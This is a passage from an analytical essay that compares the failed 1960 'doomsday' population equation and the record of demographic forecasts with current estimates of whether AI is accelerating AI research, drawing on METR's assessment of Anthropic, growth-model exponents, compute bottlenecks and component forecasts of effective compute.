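The doubling times come from the paper's general equation, which gives (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t₀ − t), or about half the time left. The paper also gives a shortcut of 0.445 times the time left, which doesn't match that equation. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, which matches the shortcut.

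The formula was only 13% too high for 2000. Notestein's 1945 projection of 3.3 billion was far worse, though he made it fifteen years earlier. But the formula did well partly because two errors cancelled out. Population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s and more slowly from the mid-1970s. The next table shows this through the time taken to add each billion people. Most of the actual dates come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021).

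| Population | Formula's date | Actual date | Years to add the last billion, formula | Years to add the last billion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 | 9 | 13 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 | 3 | 11 |

People repeatedly checked the formula against world population and found that it held up. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two of these checks, both published in *Science*. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported that population was "still ahead of schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper and its predicted doomsday.

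The totals supported Umpleby, since population reached 5 billion about two years before the formula's date. But growth was already below the formula's rate, at 1.8% a year in 1987 instead of 2.5%. Population stayed above the formula's total until the mid-1990s because it had earlier grown faster than the formula predicted.

By then the formula had agreed with new data for over three decades, which is a much harder test than fitting old data. Few AI forecasts have passed a comparable test. The formula still failed, because that agreement didn't test whether population growth would keep accelerating once parents wanted fewer children. Comparing predicted and actual growth rates would have exposed the problem in the 1970s, about twenty years before the population totals did.

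### A joke and a forecast

Demographers responded before new population data could test the equation. In March 1961 *Science* printed eleven pages of letters and a reply from von Foerster and colleagues. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that Ansley Coale, a leading American demographer, also wrote to the journal that year, and describes the debate as rich but sometimes petty.

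In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast did prove unreliable, but this took longer than he predicted.

That April, the three researchers published another piece, on the difference between projections and forecasts. By that distinction, the subtitle of their original paper is a projection, because it says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. Nobody can refute that by counting people. But the paper also makes a forecast when it says "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

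"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also made a forecast about food. The researchers concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. They predicted that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, though on their formula there would still be a square metre of land per person until about eleven hours before the population became infinite. Their food forecast was more accurate than Ehrlich's eight years later.

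The argument over how seriously to take the paper resumed in October, when the economist Javier Birchenall called its failure a "cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" in *Science*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that it was hopeless to assume unchanging conditions, and to persuade people to curb population growth before natural limits did.

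The paper contains plenty of evidence for Rocha's view. The researchers ran their formula backwards to find the date of a hypothetical Adam and got 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the historian Alan MacEachern doubts the researchers expected the world to end this November.

The date was a joke, but the researchers seriously expected population growth to keep accelerating unless people deliberately controlled it. They thought such control would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The growth rate peaked three years after the paper was published. Birchenall's criticism therefore holds even if nobody at Illinois believed the population would become infinite.

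### A new peak from the same curve

Yakovenko has since used a modified version of the formula to predict a population peak in 2030. He plots 1/N, one divided by the population, against time. On a hyperbola with k = 1, this quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero at doomsday. For 1700 to 2000 his line points to 2030, close to the original date. After 2000 the data bend away from the line and stay above zero, so he rounds off the curve with a formula borrowed from physics:

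N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

C is 263 billion. When t is far from 2030, the 32 has little effect and the curve is almost a hyperbola. The formula peaks in 2030 at 263 billion divided by 32, or about 8.2 billion people. Population then falls as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

The curve stays close to world population for three centuries, but the population has already passed the predicted peak of 8.23 billion, four years early. Even the World Bank figures Yakovenko used, which are slightly lower than the UN's, put it at 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and growth of about 70 million a year would have taken it past the peak around the end of 2025. The curve also puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, 35 years too late.

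The predicted decline is even harder to believe. A fall from 8.2 billion to 5.8 billion in 32 years averages about 75 million people a year, more than now die each year. Deaths will rise as the world ages, but births would still have to fall almost to zero. The UN expects the peak decades later, as do Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. Yakovenko allows that the decline could come a decade or two later than 2030, but his peak, like the 1960 forecast, is extrapolated from total population.

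### More people, more ideas

"Coalitions" against nature are a vague explanation for accelerating growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a clearer one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Once someone has invented a better plough, any number of people can copy it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and all of its members can use them. In Kremer's simplest model, technology A therefore improves at a rate proportional to population:

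growth rate of A = g × N

The constant g measures how inventive people are. Total output is A × N^α, where α is between 0 and 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A × N^(α−1).

Kremer added Malthus's assumption that people have more surviving children whenever they produce more than they need. Population grows until output per person is back at subsistence level, y, which gives:

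N = (A / y)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is one half, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

growth rate of N = g × N / (1 − α)

This is the 1960 equation with k = 1.

Kremer found some support for the model in a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. By about 1500, the regions with more land, and so room for more people, had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in the plants and animals that people could farm.

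Yakovenko puts more weight on energy, attributing the faster growth after 1700 to fossil fuels. He shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to population for three centuries. That correlation can't separate the effect of fuel from the effect of ideas, since people needed inventions such as the steam engine to use coal on a large scale.

### The link that broke

In Kremer's simplest model, more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and people turn the extra output into more surviving children. The last step stopped holding because people had fewer children as they got richer, for reasons still in dispute.

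The rest of the loop kept working for decades. World output, adjusted for inflation, grew roughly sevenfold between 1960 and 2020. At 1960 living standards, that output could have supported about 21 billion people, not far below the formula's 26.6 billion. Instead, population grew 2.6-fold and output per person nearly tripled.

Kremer's fuller model allows for this by having population growth speed up as poor people's incomes rise and slow down once they are well off. If population stops growing, N is constant, so technology improves at the constant rate g × N and its growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential.

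The 1960 equation could not have revealed such a change, because the researchers fitted it only to population totals. Much of the recent acceleration came from falling death rates, and deaths can't fall below zero. Even if parents had kept having large families, biology would eventually have stopped the acceleration. Critics at the time pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but other limits are much tighter.

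| Assumption | Fastest growth | Formula exceeds it from |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate of the early 1960s (about 36 per 1,000) and no deaths | 3.6% a year | 1999 |
| Ten children per woman, almost all surviving | 5.6% a year | 2009 |
| Every woman aged 15 to 49 has a baby every year, and nobody dies | Doubling in about 4 years | 2018 |
| Population doubles during one pregnancy | Doubling in 9 months | 2025 |

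The second row uses the long-run growth formula from the section on falling birth rates. Yakovenko proposes a different limit, arguing that growth had to stop accelerating once the time scale of population change, one divided by the growth rate, approached a human lifetime. That time scale never falls below 64 years in his fitted curve, but it was about 44 years when the growth rate actually peaked in 1963, so a lifetime was not a firm limit.

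Actual growth never came near the limits in the table. It peaked at 2.3% a year, when birth rates would have allowed 3.6% if nobody had died. If birth rates had stayed at that level, growth would have fallen behind the formula by 1999 at the latest. Even if every woman aged 15 to 49 had had a baby every year, growth could have kept pace only until 2018. Parents' choices made the formula fail much sooner. Some researchers now apply the same equation to AI research, where developers can add "researchers" by running more copies of a model.

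## AI that speeds up AI research

Population growth stopped accelerating once higher output no longer led people to have more children. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that AI could restore the feedback loop between population and invention. Tractors and other machines did much of the work that extra people would have done, but couldn't invent anything. A company that uses AI for research can spend money directly on more AI researchers, and their discoveries may earn it the money to run more.

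In Alexander's version, the AI doesn't have to be much smarter than a person, as long as spending more on computing produces more research. Alexander called the argument very speculative and expected growth to hit some other bottleneck eventually.

A year later David Roodman, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a formula for accelerating growth to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The formula included random shocks, so it gave a range of possible futures. In the median one, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests and could speed up sharply or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. Output in recent decades had grown more slowly than the formula implied. Most of the acceleration in his data comes from centuries when extra output still led to more people, so the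 fit can't show whether AI will restore the loop.

### When feedback causes acceleration

Economists often describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. A usually means software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that efficiency has improved 700-fold since 2019 for models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, or about 2.5-fold a year.

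The exponent λ measures how much progress rises with effort, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. If φ is 1, the same effort improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, the percentage shrinks as A rises, because ideas get harder to find.

If AI does the research and R grows in proportion to A, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). In the formula, this rate rises without limit if φ + λ is above 1, stays constant if the sum is exactly 1, so that growth is exponential, and falls if the sum is below 1. In the next table, the first doubling of A always takes a year.

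| φ + λ | Time for the eleventh doubling | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1 year | never |
| 1.08 | 7 months | 18.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 7.7 years |
| 2.0 | 9 hours | 2 years |

The 1960 population equation matches the last row almost exactly. Just above the threshold, growth accelerates so gradually that for years it would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

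### Estimates for AI software

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses values equivalent to λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.68, which add up to 1.08. These values are based on *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied software such as chess programs and computer vision. In that software, 1% growth in research effort went with about 1.25% growth in efficiency. This ratio, called the return to research, equals λ/(1 − φ).

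The model's developers allow for roughly tenfold uncertainty in 1 − φ. A tenfold range centred on their value would put φ + λ between 0.4 and 1.3, so we can't tell from these estimates whether software is above the threshold. The results also depend on whether researchers measure effort in dollars or people.

Research effort may not keep pace with A, either. If R grows as A^θ, the condition for acceleration becomes:

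θ × λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated both parts. They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. The more recent Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting little measurable benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive.

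Even the fourfold figure, which is probably too high, amounts to only about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling software efficiency makes research 1.9 times as productive, so θ is about 0.56. Self-sustaining acceleration would need research productivity to triple as well, which takes about 15% per point.

The result is very sensitive to how fast software has been improving. The table applies the same calculation to several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming research effort triples every year.

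| Improvement in software per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the 9% gain is already enough. That estimate is also the newest, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower the return again. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. That is a reasonable best guess, but the evidence could support either answer.

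### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment apart from free tokens. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

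The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

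METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have very little basis for judging the 80% estimate, though they have some for judging the 1.9 figure.

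The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, although it had become less confident of this. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

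A doubling of speed doesn't show that acceleration will sustain itself. If AI made research more productive once and then stopped improving it, progress would speed up, then gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formally separates this case from self-amplification and shows that progress can be rapid in either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index's growth rate also nearly doubled earlier, in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. Evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be a growth rate that keeps rising while staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

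### Other companies and forecasters

Other companies have published less. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has said AI generates half of its new code. Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of its merged code, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*).

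The amount of code written is a poor measure of research productivity. Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that eight times as much code still implies a productivity gain of more than twofold under standard economic assumptions.

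METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives firmer evidence on a much narrower question. Researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger. But this was a pilot with only one task, whose goal was easy to measure.

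Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by years. In February, Kwa simplified a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated 99% automation around 2032. After METR's report, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz notes that the present speed-up is several months ahead of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*. Todd extrapolated a share of work, which can't exceed 100%, and early data give little indication of how long the last part will take.

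### Experiments need computing power

Even a very fast researcher has to test ideas and wait for the results. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work besides final training runs.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must speed up research labour to double the overall pace of progress. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if the pace doubles while training compute grows at the same rate as before, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because it is unclear how much of this is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software figure, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find since the speed-up began, so Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is now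 about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Such reports are open to doubt. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt responded to Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure that he thought it very unlikely AI helped staff as much as being able to do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how METR divides credit for that acceleration. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take a 7.4-fold labour speed-up, but a threefold speed-up is enough if Anthropic also triples its research compute. Assuming that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute, Tadepalli attributes 44% of the acceleration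 to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

Part of this dispute is about what to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the original cause. But the distinction matters for future growth, because if research compute stopped growing, only the labour part of the formula would feed back. With *GATE*'s values, φ + λ would then fall from 1.08 to about 0.90, and growth would slow.

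The main reply is that computing power is still growing quickly, and METR foresaw no significant shortage for experiments over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. AI might also learn more from smaller experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software improvements have mostly helped large models. Developers may have found these improvements because they were building large models, so a shortage of computing power could lead them to look for other kinds.

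### Steps that people still do

If people must do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up, which would be possible only if the work AI doesn't speed up used to take less than about 8% of their time. That seems very little for meetings, decisions and checking results, so the reported figure is probably too high unless AI speeds those up too.

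METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

The reply is that humans do a shrinking share of the work. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. But the last few steps that need humans could still delay full automation for a long time, because each one limits the overall pace more as the other steps get faster.

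### Harder ideas and weaker judgement

In the past, growth in staff and computing power offset the rising difficulty of research. Cotra points out that AI must keep making researchers faster just to hold progress at its new pace, because Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

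The gains from some improvements are also limited. The best result on an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. But if two processes each account for half of a model's training cost, making one free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of training and further progress then depends on the others.

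Defenders of the loop reply that ideas have been getting harder to find for decades, and that φ already accounts for this. If AI raises research effort faster than difficulty rises, progress can still accelerate. This holds in the model, but φ is estimated from past research, and the next improvements may be harder or easier to find than it implies.

Models are also weak at the kind of judgement that METR's design tests measured, such as knowing which experiment is worth doing. They can partly make up for this by trying more ideas. One Anthropic researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's argument. But if one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in twenty of a model's, the model needs four times as many experiments for each success. Weak judgement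 therefore makes any shortage of computing power worse.

AI's judgement may be improving too. When Anthropic compared choices about its research, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models from 2025. The comparison covered individual decisions made during research, and choosing a good research programme is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate on easily checked problems but stay slow towards major breakthroughs.

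### Research or products

The population loop broke because parents who could have had more children used their higher incomes in other ways, not because of any of these bottlenecks. Between 1960 and 2020, population grew as output^θ, with θ about 0.5. The exponent would have been 1 if people had used all the extra output to support more people at the same standard of living.

AI companies could make a similar choice and use better models to serve more customers, cut prices or keep research at the same level with fewer staff. If a company used all its gains to cut costs, R would stay constant and θ would be zero.

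Selling AI products can pay for more research, whereas parents who spent more on themselves did not have more children as a result. A chip that serves customers can't run an experiment at the same time, but its earnings may pay for several chips later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that money buys computing power.

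Competition also pushes AI companies to reinvest, since a company that cuts research may lose its customers to one that doesn't. This incentive would weaken if customers stopped paying extra for better models, or if AI got better at research without getting much better at other work. Companies might then earn more by lowering costs than by training the next model.

The most useful data would be how much computing power each company gives to research, and what share of its total that is. A falling share wouldn't by itself show that the loop had weakened, because research compute can still grow quickly if the total grows faster. To show that, research compute and the number of researchers would both have to grow more slowly while revenue or profits kept rising. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how computing power is used, research staff, and the share of research spending that goes to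 equipment instead of people.

Companies have begun to release some data on AI's role in their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates computing power, and gives a first set of figures. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

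For now, OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that companies are putting a growing share of AI's work back into research. But one company's figure over six months is weak evidence of what companies will do once research becomes more expensive or products become more profitable. Annual figures from several companies could reveal a shift away from research before it slowed their models' progress, much as falling birth rates were visible long before population totals diverged from the 1960 curve.

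## Forecasting from components: the record and an AI example

Pearl and Reed's curve and the 1960 equation used only population totals. Professional demographers mostly use the component method, which projects births, deaths and migration separately by age group and combines the results. AI forecasters can do something similar by projecting growth in spending, hardware and algorithms separately.

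### One step forward

The table projects an imaginary country 20 years ahead, without migration.

| Age | Now, millions | Share surviving 20 years | In 20 years, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 30 | 98% | 31.1 |
| 20–39 | 24 | 96% | 29.4 |
| 40–59 | 17 | 80% | 23.0 |
| 60–79 | 8 | 30% | 13.6 |
| 80 and over | 1 | 0% | 2.4 |
| Total | 80 | | 99.5 |

Survivors move down one row. Of the 30 million people under 20, 98% survive, so 20 years later there are 29.4 million people aged 20–39. The top row depends on births. Suppose all mothers are aged 20–39 and women have 2.4 children each. That age group averages 26.7 million people over the period, half of them women, so they have about 32 million babies, 97% of whom are still alive at the end.

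The UN uses five-year steps and age groups, treats men and women separately and includes net migration, as Keilman explains in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998). It does this for almost every country and adds up the results.

If women in the example had 1.8 children each, the forecast would be about 92 million. Cutting births by a quarter lowers the total by only 8%, because more than two thirds of the people in the original forecast are already alive. This advantage fades after about 25 years. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) points out that forecasters then have to guess how many mothers there will be as well as how many children each will have.

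### The record for world totals

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The National Research Council compared this with an estimate of 6.06 billion, which made the projection 3.6% too high after 42 years. The UN's projections for 2000 were all too high, by 2.8% on average. The worst, from 1968, was 7% too high, which meant it overstated the growth between 1968 and 2000 by about a sixth.

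Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared projections made since 1968 with newer estimates. Most were within 1% or 2% of those estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000, which makes the old projections look slightly more accurate.

Most projections from the 1950s were much worse. They were often off by more than 10%, according to a 2001 study by Keilman cited by Our World in Data. The earliest ones were too low, partly because they started with about 100 million too few people in China, which held its first modern census in 1953.

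The 1958 projection was much more accurate, but partly by luck. The next table uses Keilman's comparison of its birth and death rates with later estimates.

| Period | Births per 1,000 people too high by | Deaths per 1,000 people too high by | Error in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–60 | 3.4 | 7.7 | −0.43 points |
| 1965–70 | 3.2 | 7.6 | −0.44 points |
| 1975–80 | 8.7 | 6.0 | +0.27 points |
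| 1985–90 | 10.1 | 7.7 | +0.24 points |

The projected birth and death rates were both far too high throughout. At first the excess deaths made projected growth too slow, and from the mid-1970s the excess births made it too fast. By 2000 the errors had largely cancelled out, so the forecast of total population was good. But anyone who relied on the projected births or deaths would have been badly misled.

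### Countries, ages and length of forecast

Forecasts for single countries were much less accurate than those for the world. The next table gives average errors, ignoring direction, for projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. The National Research Council also calculated how accurate a forecaster would have been by assuming that each country's latest five-year growth rate would continue.

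| Years ahead | Official projections | Constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 14.5% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 22.6% |

The constant-rate forecasts have an unfair advantage because they start from population figures as demographers later revised them. After allowing for this, they had about a third more error than the official projections for countries and about nine times more for the world total.

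Simple extrapolation is harder to beat over short periods. Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, tested it on 24 world regions between 1950 and 1975. Continuing the recent growth rate predicted total population five or ten years ahead slightly more accurately than the UN's component method did. The component method is more useful over longer periods, when growth rates have time to change, and for forecasting the number of children or pensioners.

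Projections were also less accurate for smaller countries. Those made 20 years ahead were off by an average of 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for countries with at least 100 million. The largest errors by age were for the very young and the very old. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the number of children under five was 12% too high and the number of people aged 80 and over was 12% too low. Errors for people of working age were usually within 2%.

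World totals did better because a figure that was too high for one country often offset one that was too low for another. Migration errors cancel out completely, since moving a migrant to the wrong country doesn't change the world total. If a total has n equally large parts, each with a typical error of s, its own typical error is:

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two parts. With ten regions and uncorrelated errors, the total's error is 32% of a region's. With a correlation of 0.1, which the National Research Council assumed for world regions, it is 44%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, adding up the regions doesn't reduce the error.

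### Where the errors came from

Some forecasts began with an inaccurate estimate of the current population. The UN changed its estimate of the world's 1950 population 17 times between 1951 and 1996. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, when demographers had expected 123 million. Errors in the starting population account for at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections, but about 10% in 30-year projections.

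Over longer periods, slow revision of assumptions caused larger errors. Keilman compared world death rates for ten UN forecasts, and all ten assumed too many deaths in every period. When the UN finally raised its life expectancy assumptions sharply, it overshot. One set of projections was 1.5 years too low on world life expectancy for 1985–90, and the revision two years later was 0.9 years too high.

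Forecasters also missed turning points, including the start and end of the baby boom. Stoto found that every US Census Bureau projection starting in 1945 or 1950 was too low, and every one starting between 1955 and 1970 was too high. The starting year explained more than 95% of the variation in their errors. Several forecasts made in the same year for different dates are therefore little more than one test of the forecaster.

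### Why high and low variants are not probability ranges

Agencies have often published high and low variants alongside their main projection. They usually attached no probability to these variants, so the range between them can't be read as the limits of what is likely.

The UN's high and low variants changed only fertility, and made it high or low in every country at once. That exaggerates the uncertainty for the world, where some errors cancel out. For a single country, they leave out much of the uncertainty, including errors in migration and the starting population. In 50-year projections for 13 large countries, the gap between the high and low variants was typically 31% of the main projection. The National Research Council calculated that a 95% range would need to be 73% wide. For the world, the UN's gap was 32%, when 22% would have been enough.

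The variants for seven world regions contained the true population less than 20% of the time in five-year projections and about 40% of the time in projections of 20 years or more.

Another problem is that combining several extreme assumptions can produce a very unlikely scenario. If fertility, life expectancy and immigration each have an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding their high assumption, the chance that all three do so is about one in 64,000. The combination may also be extreme for one result and ordinary for another. In the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, the number of working-age people varied by 26% either way and the number of older people by 27%, but the ratio between them varied by only 3% because both groups were large in the high variant and small in the low one.

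### Ranges from past errors

Past forecasts offer a better way to set a range. Stoto converted each error into an error in the average yearly growth rate, so that forecasts of different lengths and for different populations could be compared. If the typical error is σ, a 95% range after T years is roughly:

N₀ × e^((r − 2σ)T) to N₀ × e^((r + 2σ)T)

N₀ is the starting population and r is the projected growth rate. For the United States, Stoto used a σ of 0.3 percentage points, which was optimistic because the Census Bureau's record implied about 0.5. Starting from 1975, the 95% range for the population in 2000 was 224 to 302 million, and the two-thirds range was 241 to 280 million. The census counted 281.4 million people, which was within the wider range and just above the narrower one.

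The National Research Council used a more elaborate version, simulating 10,000 futures in which errors could be correlated between countries and over time. Its 95% range for world population in 2050 was 7.9 to 10.9 billion, around a UN projection of 8.9 billion. The UN now expects about 9.7 billion, well above the old projection but inside the range. Both methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones, so neither allows for a kind of surprise that isn't in the record.

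### A component forecast for AI

For AI, the quantity to forecast could be *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for algorithms and data that get more from each calculation. *Algorithmic efficiency*, called software efficiency in the previous section, measures the adjustment. Yearly growth then has three components:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × gain in computing per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

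With illustrative factors of 2.5, 1.4 and 3, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year and doubles every 3.5 months. If spending growth drops from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold, effective compute still grows about fivefold a year and doubles about every five months. After five years, it would be about 3,300 times today's level instead of 128,000 times. Extending a single line through past effective compute would hide this difference.

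More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses. Because chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, spending on the largest training runs must have grown about 3.8-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that of chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, spending would grow about 1.9-fold a year.

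Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Assumption | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth in training compute | 3.8× | 1.3× | 10× | about 50× |
| Training compute grows like chip sales | 1.9× | 1.3× | 10× | about 25× |
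| The same, with lower efficiency gains | 1.9× | 1.3× | 3× | about 7× |
| Flat spending, lower efficiency gains | 1.0× | 1.3× | 3× | about 4× |

The forecast depends more on which efficiency estimate is used than on which of the two spending trends is used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with results ranging from no gain to fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the improvement at 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing ability might fall 60-fold a year. These estimates measure partly different things. For example, better training data counts towards the higher figures but not towards Gundlach's.

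If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year and Epoch AI's range for efficiency is right, there is an 80% chance that effective compute grows between tenfold and 250-fold a year, assuming errors in the two estimates are independent. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from efficiency, so better data on spending would barely narrow the range.

### Why falling prices are not a fourth factor

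Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Multiplying the illustrative 10.5 by 13 to get 137-fold growth would count the same improvements twice.

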